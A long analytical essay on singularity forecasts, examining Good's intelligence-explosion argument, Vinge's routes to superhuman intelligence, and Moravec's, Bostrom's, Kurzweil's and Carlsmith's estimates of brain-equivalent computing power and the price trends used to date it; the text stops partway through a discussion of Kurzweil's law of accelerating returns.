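# Computing Power and Other Routes to a Technological Singularity: The Arguments Behind the Forecasts

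## What a singularity forecast claims and where computing power enters

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. Writers have been predicting dates for it since around 1960, and many of the dates come from the same calculation. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs, project when falling computer prices will make that much computation cheap, and expect machines as intelligent as people soon afterwards. Other proposed routes rely on biology, or on people working very closely with machines, and seem at first not to need this calculation.

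### Three ideas under one name

The word "singularity" covers at least three ideas, and evidence for one of them can be no evidence at all for another.

The oldest is about the pace of change in general. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, and as Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), one conversation turned on the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam doesn't date the conversation, and his sentence contains no thinking machines. (In mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so that watching it on the way in won't tell you where it ends up. Whether either man meant the technical sense is anyone's guess, but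 it fits.)

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

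This argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it depends heavily on how hard such a machine is to build. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that stopping at ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could reach it could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost, a figure he doesn't derive. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) has the same step. It proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then adding a small percentage to reach that of the baby Newton. In a note, Good considered that a brain above a certain size might become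 unmanageable, as firms and countries can, but he preferred more mundane explanations of why people aren't cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy.

The explosion argument doesn't imply a date, and the dates Good attached to it were guesses. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that in 1962 Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 1978. Good later wrote that such a machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he changed his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years.

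The third idea is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, by whatever means. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, which Vinge expected to produce, on its own, "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He used an analogy with evolution to argue that prediction would fail. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. If new minds outdid people by a similar margin, human models could not predict the future.

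One of these ideas can be true while another is false. Technology could accelerate for a century without producing a mind cleverer than today's cleverest people. A superhuman machine could also arrive without setting off an intelligence explosion, if each improvement in design were harder to find than the one before. Good's argument doesn't depend on computers getting cheaper. Computing power enters mainly through Vinge's version, because he relied on past progress in computer hardware to explain why he expected superhuman minds within a particular few decades.

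### Measuring computing power, and what Moore's law means

"Computing power" can refer to a rate or to a total. The rate is the number of elementary operations a machine carries out each second. Researchers now usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and write the rate as FLOP/s. Older work often uses millions of instructions per second (MIPS). The total is the rate multiplied by the running time, so a machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Whether a machine can keep pace with a brain depends on the rate, while the cost of training an AI model depends on the total.

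The rate in turn depends on how fast each part works and how many parts work at once. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and thought they would probably be about a million times as fast as the brain. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working in parallel. Even if one processor could do the work of a million neurons, matching the cortex would take five thousand processors, without counting the connections. This is roughly why he thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel".

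An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and a doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, and it takes about 3.3 doublings to gain one order of magnitude. That is five years with a doubling time of 18 months, and a little under seven with a doubling time of two years. Underestimating the brain's computation by a factor of ten therefore shifts the forecast by only five to seven years, so forecasters who extrapolate hardware can work with rough estimates of the brain, up to a point.

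Steady doubling also never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense, since the quantity is finite at every date. For that, the doubling time has to shrink. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is T + T/2 + T/4 + ... = 2T, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Physical limits would presumably stop the growth before then. The historical trend in hardware resembles steady doubling, while Good's explosion, in its most dramatic form, resembles growth with a shrinking doubling time.

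The usual name for the hardware trend is Moore's law, after the engineer Gordon Moore, and people use the name for three different things:

- the number of components on a chip, which doubles about every two years (Moore's law proper);
- the speed at which a processor works;
- the price of an operation, or, turned round, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, doesn't separate them. In *Turing's Prophecy*, he says that computing speeds and densities double every 18 months under Moore's law, then immediately restates this in terms of the computer one can buy.

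Component counts, processor speed and the price of computation needn't change together. Doubling a chip's components doesn't make computation cheaper if its price also doubles. Operations can get cheaper while processor speed stays the same, because manufacturers can put more processors side by side, though this only helps with work that can be divided into parallel pieces. If Good was right about the brain, imitating one is work of that kind. The argument from hardware to a singularity depends on the trend in price, so a chart of component counts supports it only together with evidence about what the chips cost and how much useful work they do.

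### The hardware argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The human brain performs a finite amount of computation, which one can estimate.
2. The price of that amount of computation falls at a predictable rate.
3. Once the hardware is affordable, the software for human-level intelligence follows.
4. Human-level machines lead on to superhuman ones.
5. Superhuman machines speed up further progress, including progress in making better machines.

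The brain estimate and the price trend together give only a date when hardware as powerful as the brain should be cheap. The claim about software turns this into a date for human-level AI, and the last two premises lead from human-level AI to a singularity. Rejecting any one of these premises removes the reason to expect a singularity at that particular time, but doesn't show that one won't happen.

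Vinge doesn't list the premises, but his paper contains some version of nearly all of them and some of the better reasons to doubt them.

He reported estimates of the brain's computing power from a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer company, held in August 1992. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of a human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could make the gap as large as ten orders of magnitude. The majority agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes 15 years and closing a gap of ten takes 50, so the date of parity could be 2007 or as late as 2042, depending on which minority was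 right about the brain.

The brain estimate may also be the wrong target. Good pointed out that neurons are unreliable and that the brain's efficiency must depend partly on redundancy, so a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than a brain performs. Hidden complexity inside neurons would raise the requirement, and we can't tell the size of either effect just by counting neurons.

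Vinge called progress in hardware an "amazingly steady curve", but he didn't think it was guaranteed to continue. If the gap really was ten orders of magnitude, he thought the curves might level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The result would be very powerful computers that never "wake up". On this view, the price trend continues only if machines take over more and more of the design work, so a forecaster who extends it for decades is also assuming a fair amount of progress in automation.

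The premise about software seems to me by far the weakest part of Vinge's own presentation. He mostly argued that powerful hardware is necessary, which is far from showing that it is sufficient. Until computers are as powerful as a brain, he thought, it is probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence from them. (He allowed that weaker hardware might run a human equivalent that thinks very slowly, but thought this far-fetched.) He expected developing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", and so expected self-aware machines only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

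Vinge (2013) went further in *Technological Singularity*, a later, annotated version of the paper. He called the software problem the strongest argument against a singularity, because people might have all the raw computing power they need and never manage to organise the parts. He half-jokingly proposed a counterpart to Moore's law, in which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. If so, exponential progress in hardware would add the same fixed amount of useful ability each decade, because the logarithm of a steadily doubling quantity rises in a straight line. Going from a million units of hardware power to a billion would make the software one and a half times as effective.

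The step from human-level to superhuman machines looks easier if "superhuman" just means faster. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and more hardware can plausibly produce it once a human-equivalent mind exists. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, and he doubted that speed alone would produce it. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Cheap computation therefore supports the step to weak superhumanity but leaves the step to strong superhumanity mostly unargued, even though Vinge thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity.

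Vinge's view of the last premise is close to Good's. He argued that greater intelligence makes progress faster, and he saw no reason why that progress shouldn't include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time.

### Four routes, and how much they share

A machine that thinks is only one of the ways in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to come about. He listed four:

- Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
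- Large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers so intimate that one may reasonably consider the users superhuman.
- Biological means of improving the natural human intellect.

Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, which he thought was very likely an easier route than pure AI. Good had also expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together, but only as a stage on the way to the ultraintelligent machine.

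Vinge gave the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, because if one fails, another may succeed. But the four routes are four separate chances only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and he went on to write that the first three "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware". A long stall in hardware would set back intelligent machines, networks and interfaces all at once.

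Vinge made this claim more strongly in later versions of the paper. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, drops the words "in large part" and says simply that the three depend on hardware. The later annotated version adds that biological improvement depends on it too, "although in an indirect way", but doesn't explain how. Presumably he meant that biologists use computers to collect and analyse their data, but so do scientists in almost every other field.

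Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend when he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had already been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In a note in the later version, dated 2003, he still considered those dates reasonable, and as of late 2026 about four years remain. Oddly, his forecast leaves little time for developing software once the hardware is ready. Counting ten to forty years from the 1992 workshop puts hardware parity between 2002 and 2032, and Vinge expected thinking machines only some time after parity. Yet his own end date, 2030, is two years before the latest date for parity. Either he expected parity in the first half of that range, or he expected one of the other routes to produce greater-than-human intelligence first.

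These routes depend on hardware in different ways, and some may hardly depend on it at all. An artificial mind needs enough operations per second to do the thinking. In a network, people already do much of the thinking, and the computers store and carry what they produce. An interface needs some computing to interpret signals from a brain, but the difficulty of getting signals in and out may limit it long before a shortage of operations per second does. Biological improvement might use computers only as laboratory equipment, or hardly at all. In 1962, Good proposed specially breeding men and women as a fallback in case machine intelligence reached a limit.

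## How much computing power equals a human brain

The hardware argument begins with an estimate of brain-equivalent computing power, the amount a machine would need to match what a human brain does. Published estimates range from about 10^12 operations per second to more than 10^20. Estimators can't measure the number directly because neurons don't execute instructions. Instead, they choose a part or property of the brain that they can express in computing terms and scale up from it, and a single choice can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

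### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than most neural tissue, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. A million nerve fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. Each signals differences in light, over space or time, in its own patch of the image, so Moravec counted one image as a million detections of edges or motion. The retina gets through about ten images a second, and a robot vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection. That gives

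1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 million instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, and multiplied. The result is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He granted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, and a detailed simulation of the brain would need far more computing power.

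Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. He calculated that an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two players about equal in usable computing power as well as in skill.

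This check is weak evidence because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one thirtieth is just the figure that Moravec's estimate requires. If he had estimated the brain at 10 billion MIPS, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would have sounded about as reasonable for an organ that didn't evolve to play chess. The 3 million MIPS also depends on Deep Blue's method, which was to search enormous numbers of positions. If a program had played equally well with a tenth of the instructions, the machine's figure would have been a tenth as large, but we would have learned nothing new about Kasparov.

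### How much bigger is the brain than the retina?

The multiplication by 100,000 does most of the work in the estimate, and it's the step most open to attack. By Moravec's own counts, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. The ratio is 1,000, so scaling by neurons gives 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his answer. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who commented on the paper when it came out, made this objection with a ratio of between 1,000 and 10,000. (He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, which must be a slip, since a lower ratio makes it too large.)

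Moravec replied that volume is a better guide to a brain's computing power than neuron count. Two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximise the useful computation in a given volume, regardless of the number of cells. One neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of fifty small ones.

That's a fair argument for using volume, but Moravec's volume for the retina is far too small. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is a thirty-thousandth of the brain's volume, so his ratio of 100,000 implies a retina of only about 0.3 square centimetres. An adult eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so its surface is about 18 square centimetres. The retina lines more than half of the inside, or roughly ten square centimetres. At Moravec's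 thickness, the brain is then only 3,000 times as large as the retina, and at half that thickness, 6,000 times.

With this correction, his method gives 3 to 6 million MIPS, fairly close to the 1 million from counting neurons and at least fifteen times below the figure he published. If the brain runs at 3 million MIPS, Deep Blue had as much computing power as Kasparov's whole brain, and Kasparov would have had to use all of it for chess, as efficiently as the machine did, to keep up. Perhaps the corrected figure is too low, or perhaps the number of instructions a search program uses is a poor measure of what a brain does when playing chess, but the match isn't enough to determine which.

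The retina may also not be typical of the brain. Sandberg pointed out that it is highly optimised, repetitive and flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could pack in much more computing. Moravec accepted that the retina was untypical but said his estimate for the brain could be either too high or too low as a result. It would be too high if evolution had made the retina unusually efficient because vision is so important, and too low if the need to stay thin and transparent had limited the retina.

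### The estimates of 1976

Moravec had made two earlier estimates by different methods, and both were much lower. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, used the PDP-10, a computer typical of large AI laboratories at the time, as his unit. His 1998 paper rates a PDP-10 at 0.655 MIPS, which allows a comparison.

Moravec estimated the computing power of the visual system alone. He assumed that the optic nerve has a million fibres and carries ten images a second, and that the visual cortex is thick enough for a thousand successive layers of simple processing. This makes 10 billion simple operations a second, each applied to one point of an image. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image, so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to about 100,000 because a general-purpose computer needn't apply every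 operation to every part of every picture. That is about 65,000 MIPS, the unit used later.

For the whole brain, he treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that is either firing or not and can change once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. The PDP-10 can carry out one of about 2^27 distinct instructions each microsecond, which gives at most 27 million bits per second, or nearer 10 million because different sequences of instructions can end in the same state. He called the gap "about a million", though the 10 million figure makes it four million. A million PDP-10s come to 0.66 million MIPS.

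The 1998 target is therefore about 150 times the 1976 one. The 1976 figure is close to the retina method's result based on neuron counts, but this may be luck, because the 1976 figure assumes that neurons use their full capacity to switch every millisecond. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) uses an average of about one pulse per second per neuron, and cites a simple neural model in which the network loses roughly one bit of information per pulse. By that measure the brain processes about 10^11 bits a second, 400 times fewer than Moravec assumed.

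### Counting signals between neurons

Many other estimates start from synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. The estimator multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of signals each carries per second, then by the number of operations each signal is worth. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, collected several of these estimates and found a range of about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, though they don't all use the same basic operation. Most of the variation comes from the assumed numbers of synapses and signals. Agreement among the estimates is weak evidence, since they share an approach and would all be wrong if it were.

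The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate is at the top of that range. As Carlsmith reports it, Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at every synapse, and 5 bits per signal. These multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom gave as 10^17 operations per second. The rate of 100 signals a second looks far too high. According to figures that Sandberg cites, neurons averaging much more than three signals a second would use more energy than the brain normally consumes. At three signals a second, Bostrom's product falls below 10^16.

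Kurzweil used both approaches in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He scaled up from work on simulating the parts of the auditory system that locate sounds, and estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. From a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, he estimated 10^15. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse, which gave an upper estimate of 10^19. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, reports that he put all living human brains together at about 10^26 computations per second, or 10^16 each for ten billion people.

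Carlsmith's own conclusions rest on conversations with more than thirty experts and on four kinds of evidence:

- the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
- the computation that artificial systems need to do the job of one part of the brain, scaled up, as in Moravec's method;
- the brain's energy use, which sets a ceiling;
- the rate at which information moves around the brain.

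He relied most on models of the brain's mechanisms and found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. He gave estimates from the retina less weight, partly because it's unclear how much computation it takes to fully reproduce what a retina does. His publisher has since added a note that some of the content may be outdated.

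The energy ceiling comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at a given temperature. Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and got at most 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. He used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, but the standard formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature, which would lower the ceiling to about 7 × 10^21. Real brains probably operate far below either figure. Sandberg estimated that the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, about eleven orders of magnitude below his ceiling.

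Machines that already do part of a brain's job provide some evidence against the highest figures. If a brain performs 10^22 operations a second, a graphics processor that performs 10^11 has one hundred-billionth of a brain's power. Yet by 2016, as Sandberg noted, such processors could transcribe speech reasonably well, which is surely more than a hundred-billionth of what a brain does. Carlsmith cites a similar argument by the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared several deep learning systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

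| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 40 billion neurons as switches | about 7 × 10^11 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Same method, scaled by neuron count | Retina has 1/1,000 of the neurons | 10^12 |
| Same method, larger retina | Ten square centimetres of retina | 3–6 × 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals at synapses | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulated brain regions, scaled up | 10^14 to 10^15 |
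| Kurzweil, 2005, upper figure | 1,000 calculations per signal | 10^19 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly models of mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 |

### How much a single neuron computes

All the estimates based on synapse counts would be too low if neurons did a great deal of computing internally. Some participants in the 1992 workshop that Vinge described suspected that they do, and the work Vinge cites for their view includes a model of computation in the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside a cell. Paul Hughes, another commenter on Moravec's 1998 paper, argued that the tiny tubes in this scaffolding could raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. The physicist Włodzisław Duch replied that every cell with a nucleus has these tubes, including single-celled organisms, and that he saw no evidence that the tubes compute anything.

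Moravec's better answer was that his method starts with what the whole retina does, so it already includes the contribution of every mechanism inside its cells, known or unknown. If a program running at 1,000 MIPS gives the same output, it doesn't matter how complicated the neurons are. The answer works for the retina unless the retina does something useful that nobody has noticed. It doesn't extend to the rest of the brain if the neurons there do more than those in the retina.

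A better-supported candidate for hidden computing is the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and applies one non-linear function to the total. But each branch may first apply a function of its own. Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear function. The simple neuron needs 1,010 FLOP, and one with ten branches of 100 inputs each needs 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, they can't outnumber the inputs, so the total FLOP can rise at most about elevenfold.

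This reassuring result depends on how the original budget is set. It assumes that the model processes every input at every time step, whereas the synapse estimates count only the signals that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs averaging one signal a second receives about one signal per millisecond, which takes perhaps one FLOP to process. If 100 branches each need ten FLOP every millisecond, the total is 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, a thousand times as much computation.

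Different models of the same cell can also differ about a hundredfold in the computation they need. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich designed a model that needs 13 and, by his account, still reproduces the main firing patterns of real neurons. Simulating 100 billion neurons in real time would take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with Izhikevich's.

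The most striking evidence in Carlsmith's report that neurons are complex comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, but a much smaller one with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the electrical effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation. Running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. Scaled to the whole brain, that is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly 1.5 million times the figure for Izhikevich's model.

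Carlsmith didn't treat this as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were predicting the cell's voltage and the timing of its pulses perhaps more precisely than the brain's abilities require. A system can also be hard to predict without doing anything useful. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, even though the hurricane does no useful computing. The energy ceiling is another reason for doubt, because if neurons together performed 2 × 10^21 irreversible operations a second, the brain would be running within a factor of ten of the physical limit. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test: teaching a real neuron a task that needs a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures.

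Until someone runs a test of this kind, experts' estimates depend a lot on where they put the burden of proof. Some of the people Carlsmith spoke to assumed that simple models are adequate until somebody shows otherwise. Others started with the brain's full biological complexity and wanted proof before leaving any of it out. Neither group can easily convince the other with the present evidence.

### Brains don't perform FLOPs

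Another objection is that measuring a brain in FLOP/s is a category mistake, because neurons exchange electrical pulses and chemicals, and nothing in a brain multiplies decimal numbers.

This is right as a point about equivalence. The result depends heavily on the direction of measurement. Moravec rated a person's ability to carry out a computer's instructions at under a millionth of a MIPS, fourteen orders of magnitude below his estimate for the brain. But the hardware argument needs only a number of FLOP/s that would be *enough* to do what a brain does. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. The steel bridge has no true equivalent in bricks, but one can still work out that 100,000 bricks would carry the same load.

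As the bridge comparison also shows, such an estimate gives an amount of computing power that is enough if somebody has the right design, but the minimum could be much lower. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. If much of human thinking is that inefficient, a machine designed from scratch might match people with far less computation than any of these estimates. The estimates also all assume that an ordinary computer can in principle do what a brain does, which the physicist Roger Penrose and some others deny.

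FLOP/s also don't measure memory or the speed of moving data. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. He was pleased that this matched his processing estimate of 100 million MIPS, because computers have historically had about one megabyte per MIPS. If the retina correction is right and the processing requirement is 3 million MIPS, memory becomes the more demanding requirement by that ratio.

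### Turning errors into years

The usual reply is that this uncertainty hardly matters, because steady doubling soon makes up for a large error. If computing power doubles every T years, an error by a factor of E moves the date of parity by T × log2(E) years. A hundredfold error is 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. Moravec used the same conversion when he told the economist Robin Hanson that a hundredfold increase in researchers' computing power would give them "about a seven year advantage", since he thought computers were then doubling in performance every year.

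| Error in the brain estimate | Doublings | Years at 12 months | Years at 18 months | Years at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 million times | 23.3 | 23 | 35 | 47 |

The reply mostly succeeds for the retina dispute, because the hardware arrives within the same decade or so whether the right figure is 1 million MIPS or 100 million. It doesn't succeed for the full range of expert opinion. The most and least optimistic groups at the 1992 workshop were seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 35 years at an 18-month doubling time. That is longer than the period from 2005 to 2030 in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence. Even the majority's agreement on ten to forty years was very loose, since at the same doubling time computing power grows by a factor of 100 in ten years and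 100 million in forty.

The logarithmic argument also holds only if computing power keeps doubling at its old pace. If the doubling time stretched to five years, a hundredfold error would delay parity by 33 years, and if progress stopped short of the target, parity would never come. The larger the error, the more doublings the forecaster has to assume. Vinge had the same worry about a gap of ten orders of magnitude.

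The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether today's hardware is enough. Carlsmith's example was a processor that delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000 in 2020. At that price, hardware for his plausible range would cost between $1,000 and $10 million, and 10^21 FLOP/s would cost $100 billion. For a laboratory buying the machines now, the cost rises in proportion to the estimate, not to its logarithm.

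## The falling price of computation and the dates drawn from it

Once forecasters have settled on a figure for the brain, they need three more numbers to get a date: a budget, the computing power that the budget buys today, and the doubling time of price-performance. The rule is

years to wait = doubling time × log2(computing power needed ÷ computing power the budget buys now)

The table of historical machines in Moravec's 1998 paper ends with a 1997 Gateway personal computer that ran at 350 MIPS and cost $2,950, or 119 MIPS for $1,000. His target of 100 million MIPS for $1,000 was about 840,000 times higher, which requires 19.7 doublings. Computers would reach it in 2017 at 12 months per doubling, in 2026 at 18 months, and in 2036 at 24 months. Moravec thought computers were then doubling in performance every 12 months, yet he forecast the 2020s, so he seems to have allowed some extra time.

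The forecast date also depends on the budget. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought a machine that does what people do makes economic sense only when it costs less than a person. A buyer with $1 million gets the same computing power ten doublings sooner, but Moravec preferred to wait because prices fall exponentially, while extra money brings "merely linear increases".

### Dates from the price of transistors

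In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, which considered how many components a chip should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. With too few, packaging costs too much per component, and with too many, too many chips come out defective. Moore observed that the cheapest number had been doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975 if the trend continued for ten years. *High-Performance Statistical Computing (HPSC)* (2025) notes that he had four years of data. In the mid-1970s he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

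In 1976 Moravec based his forecast on transistor prices. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965, and by 1976 the transistors in a pocket calculator cost about a twentieth of a cent each. He read this as a tenfold fall every five years, which means that the number of transistors a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, because microprocessors were about to go into stoves, washing machines and cars, and mass markets had pushed prices down abruptly before. After that he expected prices to return to falling tenfold every five years.

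He started with a $1,000 computer nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, and he needed a million of them to match a brain. In 1976, a million dollars bought a thousand of these computers. With prices a thousand times lower in 1986, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million.

Moravec's own later table shows how far off this was. The best value it lists for 1986 is a personal computer that ran at about half a MIPS and cost $500. At that price, a million dollars bought about 1,100 MIPS, a six-hundredth of his target. The mass market did arrive, but the best price-performance in the table rose only 44-fold between 1977 and 1986. His starting point was also too optimistic, since nothing in the table from the 1970s comes close to offering a PDP-10's power for $1,000.

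Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his dates moved afterwards. When he first wrote up the idea in 1974, he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars and taking ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put the target at 10 trillion operations per second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. (His later accounts of the book, including Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, give the personal computer's price as $10,000.)

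The supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

By then Moravec had raised the target tenfold, to 100 trillion operations per second, because he had started to scale up from the retina by volume. He could keep the date for a $1,000 machine at about 2030 only because the data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster than before.

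### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) turned this acceleration into a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray found much slower growth at the start, with speed per dollar doubling every seven years before transistors, but he also found yearly doubling after 1985.

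Kurzweil thinks progress accelerates because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and because success attracts more money. In his account, each technology eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it. He counted five in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, contains the mathematics. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

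V = c1W and dW/dt = c2V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth, W = W0e^(c1c2t). He then added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

N = c3e^(c4t) and dW/dt = c2NV

The solution is now a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially:

W = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4) e^(c4t)]

The acceleration comes entirely from the assumption about spending. If spending levels off, the model goes back to a constant doubling time. The model also includes no diminishing returns, so a given amount of computing power and money adds knowledge just as fast even after the easy improvements have been made.

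To get dates, Kurzweil fitted a curve of this shape to his machines. For calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

This gives 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000 and about 10^16, his figure for a brain, for 2023. By 2025 it gives 5 × 10^16 and a doubling time of under 11 months.

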